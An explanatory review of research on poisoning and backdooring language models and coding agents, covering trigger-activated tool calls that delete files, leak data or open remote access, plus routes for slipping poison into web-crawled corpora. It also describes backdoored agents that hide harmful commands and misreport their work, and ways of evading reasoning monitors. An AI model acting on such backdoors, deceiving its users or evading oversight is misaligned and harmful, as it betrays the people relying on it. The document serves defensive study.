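In November 2026 Microsoft published research on how attackers could take over coding agents through poisoned datasets and checkpoints. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) presents the research for security staff, and *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Northeastern University, gives the detailed experiments. In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model, publishes it as an improved coding model and then has no further control over it. The trigger is a phrase in something the agent reads while working, such as a file. The payload is a tool call, a structured request that the software around the model (the harness) carries out directly.

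The team began with about 2,400 transcripts of a larger model solving programming tasks. They made poisoned versions of some by inserting the trigger into the result of an earlier step and adding the harmful tool call to the next step. They also edited the model's written reasoning so that it mentioned the trigger. For each poisoned transcript they added a clean counterpart, which taught the models to carry on normally without the trigger. After fine-tuning two models on the mixture, they used a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks to restore lost skill.

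The models were Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have 4 and 9 billion parameters and are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. One payload deleted the user's working files, another sent a record of the user's commands to the attacker, and a third opened the computer to remote control. With 25 poisoned transcripts per 100 clean ones, the attack succeeded in 86% to 100% of trials on new tasks of the kind used in training. On five real software projects that the models had not seen in training, it succeeded in only 33% to 63%. With 50 poisoned transcripts per 100 clean ones, success on the real projects rose to between 84% and 95%. In a test with one payload, 10 or fewer poisoned transcripts per 100 clean ones produced no successes on the real projects.

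An attacker who publishes the model can use as much poison as the attack requires, but one who slips examples into somebody else's dataset may control only a few percent of it, and in this experiment would have failed on unfamiliar projects. The attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* worked with much smaller shares, but they were shares of pretraining text and the task was simpler, so the percentages are not comparable.

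| Model and stage | Terminal tasks | Repairs to real software | Attack success rate (one attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B, after poisoning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B, after poisoning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

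Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost skill. This is true of the smaller model, but the larger one remained 7 points worse at repairing software, mainly because it ran out of time more often. Excluding the runs that timed out shrinks the gap to about one point, but a user would probably notice an agent that fails to finish. The smaller model improved on terminal tasks, but it had extra training that the original never received. Still, a user comparing the two published models would have a reason to pick the backdoored one.

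The attack also worked in other harnesses without adaptation. In one comparison, the 4B and 9B models succeeded in 97% and 91% of trials in Claude Code, the harness used for the training transcripts. They succeeded in 74% and 77% of trials in Pi, an open-source harness, and in 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex, which formats commands differently. The team could also restrict the backdoor to Claude Code by requiring both the phrase and a tool that only Claude Code offers. Testing such a model in another harness would not reveal the backdoor, even with the phrase present.

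The attack's main weakness is that the model's reasoning mentions the trigger. When the team removed these mentions from the poisoned reasoning, success on the real projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. A program that reads the agent's reasoning could therefore catch this version. Syros and colleagues cite other researchers who trained a model to produce the attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless, so such monitoring may not be enough for long.

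### Cheaper demonstrations

Poisoning the two models took one processor, and the reinforcement learning took four. Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures on cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep, spent even less. She poisoned an open-weight model in July 2026 for under $100 in about an hour, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). An automated news digest, ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), adds that ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run an attacker's code, far fewer than the 600 to 1,200 poisoned transcripts in the Microsoft experiments. The price and the number of examples are weak evidence of how reliably such a backdoor works on unfamiliar tasks, for which the Microsoft team needed most of its poisoned transcripts.

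Paxton-Fear's result is plausible because others had done similar things. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a demonstration from early 2025, used fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single processor. An attacker may not need to train the model at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how to backdoor a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of a network. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) calls the technique Lazarus. Microsoft also found that frontier agents could identify the edited weights as abnormal.

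Deleting files is conspicuous, and an attacker may prefer to steal information quietly. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built such an attack in April 2026 for agents that remember facts about their users and can search the web. Their triggers are combinations of one to five ordinary words from a profession or hobby, so users set off the backdoor themselves by asking normal questions. The agent then does the following:

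1. It looks up what it has stored about the user, such as name, location and past conversations.
2. It encodes this information in the address of a web request that resembles a search.
3. It sends the request to the attacker's server, which poses as a source of documentation.
4. It answers the user's question, partly from what the server sends back.

The server can use its reply to obtain more information. If the attacker still lacks the user's location, the server might reply that network speed varies by region, which leads the agent to ask where the user lives. Zhang and Pei trained a separate model to write replies that search filters would rank highly and that contained no open instruction for a detector to find. They fine-tuned their agents on 2,500 examples for each trigger. The attack requires an agent with access to personal data and permission to contact any server, a combination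 they describe as common among people who run open-weight agents themselves.

### What attackers have done so far

The documented incidents mostly involve ordinary malicious software aimed at people who build or use AI. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion, which the programmer Simon Willison discusses on his blog. A malicious dataset had run its own code by exploiting two weaknesses in how the site processes datasets. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, November 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents contained a program that stole login credentials for cloud and software-development services. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake add-on for the code editor Cursor that gave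 an attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. This is a backdoor in the older sense of a hidden way into a machine, rather than a behaviour trained into a model.

Nobody has publicly documented a learned backdoor deliberately planted in a widely used model. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, found laboratory demonstrations of every component of a large attack by dormant agents, but no real case that progressed from a hidden implant to widespread destruction. The practitioners can cite this record in their favour, since criminals seem to get what they want from stolen passwords and fake add-ons. But malware leaves code for investigators to find, while a learned backdoor might leave no evidence until someone used it, so the public record probably understates learned backdoors more than malware.

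### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their investigation began in April and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as examples. The committees' chairmen compare the models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

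Several of the committees' concerns would apply even if no Chinese model contained a backdoor. The committees warn that prices may rise once companies depend on the models. They cite an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for breaking into computers, and report that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also describe break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The model worked as the attacker intended, and the victims weren't the ones running it.

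The report's fifth finding, that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, is closer to the subject of backdoors. There is some evidence for it. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a test in which Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. If a fifth of the model's programs for other customers had a serious flaw, about 24% of its programs for the contractor would have one. A tester would need roughly 1,900 programs for each type of customer to have an 80% chance of confirming such a difference, so a single user is unlikely to notice it.

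This is evidence of a risk but not of a planted backdoor. Alibaba might have trained the model to behave this way, or the model might have picked up the association from its data without anyone intending it, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. Matsuoka's scale of evidence has a separate level for released models that behave in a way that matters for security when nobody has established malicious intent. The House report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

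The companies' own conduct gives little cause for alarm. In the parts of the report it reviewed, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation that any of the three had broken a law. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and an assistant based on them handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Using these servers keeps customers' data away from the Chinese developer unless the model can send data out itself, but it would not correct a bias in the model's answers. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that companies may choose these models for their capabilities, lower cost and ease of customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

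A model's country of origin is a poor test for backdoors. Matsuoka argues that it is not evidence of one, because anyone who later fine-tunes, compresses or repackages the model can add a backdoor. In the Microsoft experiments, researchers at American institutions backdoored Chinese models. Townsend (2026), in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco research showing that a model's stated country of origin can also hide the older models from which it descends. The committees' better argument is that if a company can't rule out a backdoor and would need months to replace the model, it may be reasonable to avoid a supplier under a hostile government's influence before any evidence appears. That argument depends on trust in the supplier, so it would justify the same caution towards an unknown person's fine-tuned version of an American model.

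### Limiting what a compromised model can do

Users who cannot be sure that a model is clean can still check where it came from and restrict what it can do. A provenance record lists the models and data used to make a model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file, and a digital signature ties the file to its publisher. These measures can reveal that someone swapped the files before they reached the user. They do not help if the publisher is the attacker, who can sign a backdoored model too. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, finds that signatures and provenance records improve transparency but do not show that a model behaves safely.

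Agents also have to carry out the checks. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, that researchers disclosed in September 2026. The agents were supposed to install only a specific reviewed version of each plugin, identified by its hash, but they never verified that the installed code was that version.

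Restricting the agent protects against more of the attacks, because it works whether the harmful request comes from a backdoor, a plugin or a hostile web page. Least privilege limits an agent to the access its task requires. A sandbox is an isolated environment that prevents the agent from doing lasting damage outside it. In a sandbox that holds a copy of the user's project and has no network connection, the first Microsoft payload would delete the copy, and the other two could not reach the attacker. The data theft that Zhang and Pei describe would fail if the agent could contact only approved servers and the attacker's server was not approved. Matsuoka adds that agents should have no control over backups, since an agent that can delete both the files and the backups could leave nothing to restore.

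Some tasks need the network or the real files, and for these a person can approve each risky action. The person has to see the exact command rather than the agent's summary, because a backdoored agent in the Microsoft experiments could issue a harmful command alongside a normal one and then report only on its assigned task. Approval also works less well when an agent asks for it hundreds of times a day and the user stops reading.

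### Bad advice and flawed code

These precautions control what an agent does to a computer, but much of the harm a model can cause comes through the answers people ask it for. For example, a chatbot could recommend a bad investment whenever a certain company comes up. A sandbox can't prevent this harm because the chatbot needs no tools and the user makes the investment.

Flawed code is a similar problem. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher fine-tuned a backdoor into five open-weight models with different designs. When asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models added a potentially malicious piece of code every time. They behaved normally on every other task in the test. Even a perfect sandbox would not contain the flaw, because the code an agent writes there is meant to be run elsewhere.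 The remaining defence is code review, and reviewers can miss it.

Tampered downloads threaten people who run open-weight models, whereas customers who use a closed frontier model over the internet never download a checkpoint. Poisoned training data matters more for those customers, and a single poisoned training run could affect everyone who uses the model. The practitioners have a good case for dealing with downloads, plugins and permissions first, since attackers already exploit them. But this does not show that a backdoor in a frontier model is impossible or would do little harm.

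### Five questions of fact

The four cases disagree about five things that researchers can test:

1. Can outsiders get poisoned text into the training set of a large model, past the developer's filters?
2. Do larger models, trained on more data, need more poisoned documents before they learn a backdoor?
3. Do backdoors survive later training?
4. Are larger models harder to fool with crafted inputs?
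5. Can auditors find a backdoor in a model without knowing its trigger?

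## Can outsiders get poisoned text into a training set?

Few developers collect all their training text themselves. Many start from Common Crawl, an organisation that runs a crawler (a program that saves web pages and follows their links to new ones) and publishes the results. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in the pool behind Olmo 3 and all of those in FineWeb. Software then extracts the text from each page and discards most of it, and outsiders have some influence at every step of this process.

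| Step | What happens | Where a stranger can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | A program saves the pages it reaches | Anyone can put up a page, and many pages accept text from visitors |
| Link lists | A maintainer publishes addresses, and users download the content later | The content may change in between |
| Snapshots | A site such as Wikipedia publishes a copy of itself at set times | The copy may include a false edit that nobody has reverted yet |
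| Deduplication | Software removes repeated documents | It misses poison that does not closely match other text |
| Quality filters | Software scores each document and drops the worst | A good page can contain a bad paragraph |

### Expired links

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an outsider with little money would do it. Their first target was large collections of captioned images, which maintainers often publish as lists of links because the images take up too much space or belong to other people. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new image with the old caption. Carlini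 and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the maintainer and the user see different content.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
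| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release because collecting it took nearly a year, and some of the domains expired during that time.

The team bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images to descriptions. When they replaced 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misclassified the chosen image in six cases out of ten.

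Split-view poisoning matters less for language models, because a text corpus usually contains the text itself and not just links to it. But someone who buys an expired domain can still put poisoned text on it and wait for the next crawl.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling and instead publishes a full copy of itself twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps whatever an article contained when the copying program reached it. The program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace. If *t*₀ is the time at which it starts, it reaches article *i* at about

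*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ − *t*₀ in the previous snapshot).

An article that the program reached five hours into the last snapshot will therefore come up about five hours into the next one. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within half an hour. They compared their predictions with 18 months of edit records to see how long false edits tend to stay up, and made no edits themselves. They estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

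In some experiments, 250 poisoned documents have been enough to create a backdoor. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 false edits into one snapshot of English Wikipedia would take about 3,800 attempts in a single day, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that. Someone who only wanted to change what a model learns about an obscure subject would need far fewer edits and would be harder to notice.

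### What has been fixed

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of every image, so that the download program can discard any image that has changed. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Many users may leave the check off, because it also discards images that legitimate websites have resized or re-encoded. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three large datasets released after the team's warning had no hashes.

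Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia's snapshots copy articles in random order, or that each snapshot be held back for a day to include editors' corrections. The delay would let editors catch 90% of vandalism in time, up from 50%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the team reports no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to review changes.

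Carlini and colleagues also checked two datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way, and found only a reseller showing advertisements.

### Comment sections and the HALFLIFE estimate

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo's corpus. The rest comes from a huge variety of sites, and an attacker cannot know which of them a developer will use. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who gets around this by posting comments on a great many pages, much as propagandists do on social media. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that such a comment reaches the finished corpus as a product of three probabilities:

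*P*(included) = *P*(page accepts comments) × *P*(crawler and extraction keep the comment) × *P*(filters keep the page).

The researchers looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot. In the saved copies, they replaced real comments with invented questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Then they ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3.

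| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language check | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of the pages, and the overall chance that a random page yields a poisoned document is 0.13%. Removing duplicates made no difference. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those have no comment section, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments.

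The filters remove 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also remove 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments, so the poison makes little difference. The filters score a page as a whole, and a short comment under a long article barely changes the score. This probably also explains why the survival rate did not improve significantly when Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the comments over several rounds to get them past the filters.

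The estimate leaves out some obstacles. Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites, so they did not measure how many comments a real site's spam filter or moderators would remove before the crawler came back. If nine out of ten were removed, the attacker would need 63,000 comments instead of 6,300, which is still feasible for a program. Many sites also require an account. In a separate count of pages with comment sections, only 23% had a form open to anyone. The figures also describe one openly published set of filters, while the large companies keep theirs secret.

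Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Olmo's corpus. This comparison is somewhat misleading, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, and reaching it would require a poisoned comment on every page that has comments, which no attacker would come close to achieving. The estimate of how many comments an attacker needs is more useful.

HALFLIFE can also rule out a poisoning method, such as buying advertisements, which anyone can use to put text on other people's sites. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, because the slots are empty until a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do. Even when the team ran the code on 10,000 pages, they found no advertiser's text that an extraction program would have picked up.

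Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, which is a fairly good defence against fixed triggers. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase poisoned pages, a trigger phrase attached to harmful answers survived in only 6.7% of pages, and gibberish meant to make a model break down survived in 1.2%. Rewriting offers much less protection against poison that expresses an opinion. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of pages.

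Graf and colleagues next tested whether such opinions affect a model. They pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text poisoned with short exchanges favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Without poison, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of new comparisons. When poison made up 0.001% of its training tokens, it did so in 63.7%. Later instruction training on clean data removed most of the effect. The poison produced a general bias rather than a backdoor, since the effect needed no trigger.

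The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.001% share is some 520,000 tokens, or 10,000 comments. At the survival rates in the table, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to survive. If the effect depends on the poison's share of the text, a model trained on 33 trillion tokens would require more than 600 times as many.

### Why filters miss small amounts of poison

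Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 99% of poison while wrongly flagging one clean document in a thousand. It will flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones. Nobody could investigate them all, but the developer could delete them and lose only 0.1% of the corpus, far less than ordinary filters discard. It is harder to know whether the detector really catches 99%, because a developer can measure this only for kinds of poison that somebody has already thought of.

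A filter may also have nothing obvious to search for. In *Winter Soldier* (2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues taught models to give a particular response to a trigger, although neither appears as such in the training data. They intended the technique to help dataset owners prove that someone has trained on their data, but it could also plant a harmful backdoor.

They picked a random trigger of 256 tokens and a random response of up to 10. Training on this secret text directly would push a model's parameters in a certain direction. Using a model of their own, the team searched for other texts that would together push the parameters the same way. They did this by maximising

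cos(∇*L*(secret), Σ ∇*L*(poisonᵢ)),

where ∇*L* is the gradient that a text produces. The cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide.

They then trained new models on ordinary text in which these poisons made up 0.003% of the tokens. When a model with 1.4 billion parameters received the trigger, every token of a five-token response was among the model's 20 most likely continuations. For models with 360 million and 135 million parameters, the shares were 80% and 20%. By chance, a given token would be in the top 20 about 0.04% of the time. A token in the top 20 is not necessarily the one the model outputs, so the test is better evidence that the poisons influence the model than that an attacker could make it produce the response. The poisons that Bouaziz and colleagues print as an example also repeat some short fragments of the secret text, so it is not entirely absent from the training data.

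These poisons read as gibberish, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality, so a developer with ordinary filters would probably have removed them. But Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise them, and natural-looking poison may be possible. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack through fine-tuning data that got past defences stronger than a real developer could expect to have.

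Developers can also make better use of where text comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately from the article, and comparing successive crawls of a page to identify new text from visitors. Removing all comments would be the simplest defence, but it would also discard a lot of ordinary conversation that models can learn from.

### Propaganda and protest

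Some people already publish text in the hope of influencing AI, a tactic that has come to be called "LLM grooming". The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from pro-Kremlin sources. Daily Declaration (2025) reports an estimate by the American Sunlight Project that the network publishes more than 10,000 articles a day. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

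The headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) is about training data, but the NewsGuard statement the article quotes is about "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot finds by searching the web when someone asks a question. Like a prompt injection, a false claim on such a page does not change the model itself.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited the network. Almost all the citations came in answers to narrow questions that reputable sources had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues think these gaps, which they call data voids, explain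 the answers better than grooming does, because successful grooming should affect many kinds of question.

That last step is doubtful. A careful attacker would choose a narrow subject because little else is written about it, and could deliberately write the only text that fills the void. But their results make it unlikely that the network has shifted chatbots' answers about the war in general.

Later audits have produced very different figures, probably in large part because they asked different questions. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) tested five models and found much less propaganda than the earlier small studies suggested, especially in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers and found that about one in six supported claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet, according to InternetUA's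 *Дослідження* (2026). The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Two models each repeated false or contested claims in about 70% of 128 answers.

The largest of these studies is *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, who collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. These percentages did not rise before the election, and the study attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

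None of these audits traces a false answer to a model's training. Some of the Pravda network's articles are quite likely in training sets, because even if filters let through only one in a thousand, 3,600 would remain from a single year. It is unknown whether these articles have changed any model.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes campaigners who hope that enough misleading or corrupted material will make future models too unreliable to use. There is no good evidence so far that they have made any model worse. Halder and colleagues found that general damage depends on the share of bad text, which makes the campaigners' aim harder to achieve than a backdoor. A billion tokens of nonsense would be 0.003% of a 33-trillion-token corpus, even if filters removed none of it.

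### Measuring poison in real corpora

Developers could answer much of this question without publishing their data by counting how many documents from the Pravda network's known sites remain after each stage of filtering. Where the corpus is public, as with Olmo, outsiders could do the count themselves.

Researchers could measure what filters let through by placing harmless marked passages in the comment sections of sites whose owners agree, then asking developers how many reached the finished corpus. If they placed 1,000 passages and 4% survived, as Graf and colleagues estimate, about 40 would turn up, enough to distinguish that rate from 1%. Reading random documents would be far less efficient. Auditors would have to read about 12 million to have a 95% chance of finding even one of 250 poisoned documents in a billion, and they would have to recognise the poison when they saw it.

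Finding the network's articles in a corpus would not show that they had changed the model. To test whether they had, a developer could train two small models, one with the articles and one without, and compare their answers to the same questions with web search switched off.

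## Do larger models need more poison?

Posting 6,300 comments would get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus, but that is a threat only if 250 documents are enough for an attack to work. Until 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed 0.1%. If an attack does require a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. A widely used rule calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model ten times as large would need ten times as much poison. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained by that rule, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, it is 33 billion.

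Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a fixed percentage of poisoned documents was also a fixed number. Their results therefore could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

### 250 documents at every size

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

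The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned this association would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The team could measure this payload during pretraining, whereas a payload such as answering harmful requests can be measured only after a model has learned to refuse them.

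To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is much higher for random tokens than for prose, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. The result is an average, so it does not give the attack success rate, meaning the share of continuations that were gibberish.

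The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The last two columns of the table are approximate readings from the charts Anthropic published with the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents seen before perplexity jumped | Final increase in perplexity with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
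| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 150–250 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 100–200 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 100–125 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 100–125 | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same share in both, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

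"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the small differences in the table favour the attacker. The smallest model needed the most documents to learn the backdoor, and with 250 documents it learned a weaker version. With 500, the backdoor was about equally strong across the four model sizes.

### Other payloads, and poison in different places

The team repeated the test with a less destructive payload, in which the model switches from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they resumed training halfway through, using published checkpoints of the open model Pythia-6.9B, and varied the poisoned share of the new text between 0.1% and 5%. The attack success rate, counting each continuation once, depended on how many poisoned documents the model had trained on and hardly at all on their share.

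It also made no difference whether they resumed a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway, or almost at the end. Each time, the attack worked after four batches made up entirely of poison. A batch is the group of texts that the training algorithm processes before each adjustment of the parameters. Here it held 1,024 texts, so four batches are about 4,100 poisoned documents, far more than 250. The number of poisoned documents needed may therefore stay constant as the corpus grows, but it depends on the payload and how the poison is delivered.

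Part of the difference probably comes from how concentrated the poison was. Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned documents to create the backdoor when they put more of them in each batch. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned text. Five hundred poisoned documents produce only one adjustment if they share a batch, but 500 if each is in a separate batch. An outsider's documents would rarely share a batch in a large corpus, which helps the attacker. Anthropic remarks that someone who could place only one page could make it longer, but if much of a long page landed in one batch, it might work less well than several short ones.

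The number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones, again counting one answer per question. They summarised the GPT-3.5 results with the formula

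success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^β),

where *n* is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. For any given success rate, β then grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, made a much bigger difference than the clean data did. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. Developers choose the learning rate for other reasons, so they may make a poisoning attack several times easier or harder without knowing it.

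The order of the training data also mattered. The attack on Llama worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the data. When the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate almost to zero. Clean pretraining weakened the language-switching backdoor much more slowly. After five poisoned batches in a training run of 143,000, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches that followed, so each further reduction took many times more clean text than the last. Three backdoors that had all reached nearly 100% success faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, and the team could not explain why.

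### Why clean text barely dilutes a backdoor

Larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples can't fully explain why they need no more poison than smaller ones, though it is the usual explanation. If clean text strongly diluted the poison and this ability merely made up for it, a model of fixed size would need more poison when its developer added clean text. The 600-million-parameter model needed no more when trained on four times as much text, and neither did Llama with a hundred times as many examples.

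A better explanation, and the idea behind Manoj and Blum's theorem, is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Changing the model's response to the trigger would therefore do little to reduce the training loss on clean text.

However, a model can fail to learn something that appears many times in its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts their models could recall. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Recall began to improve steadily once the biographies' share passed 30%.

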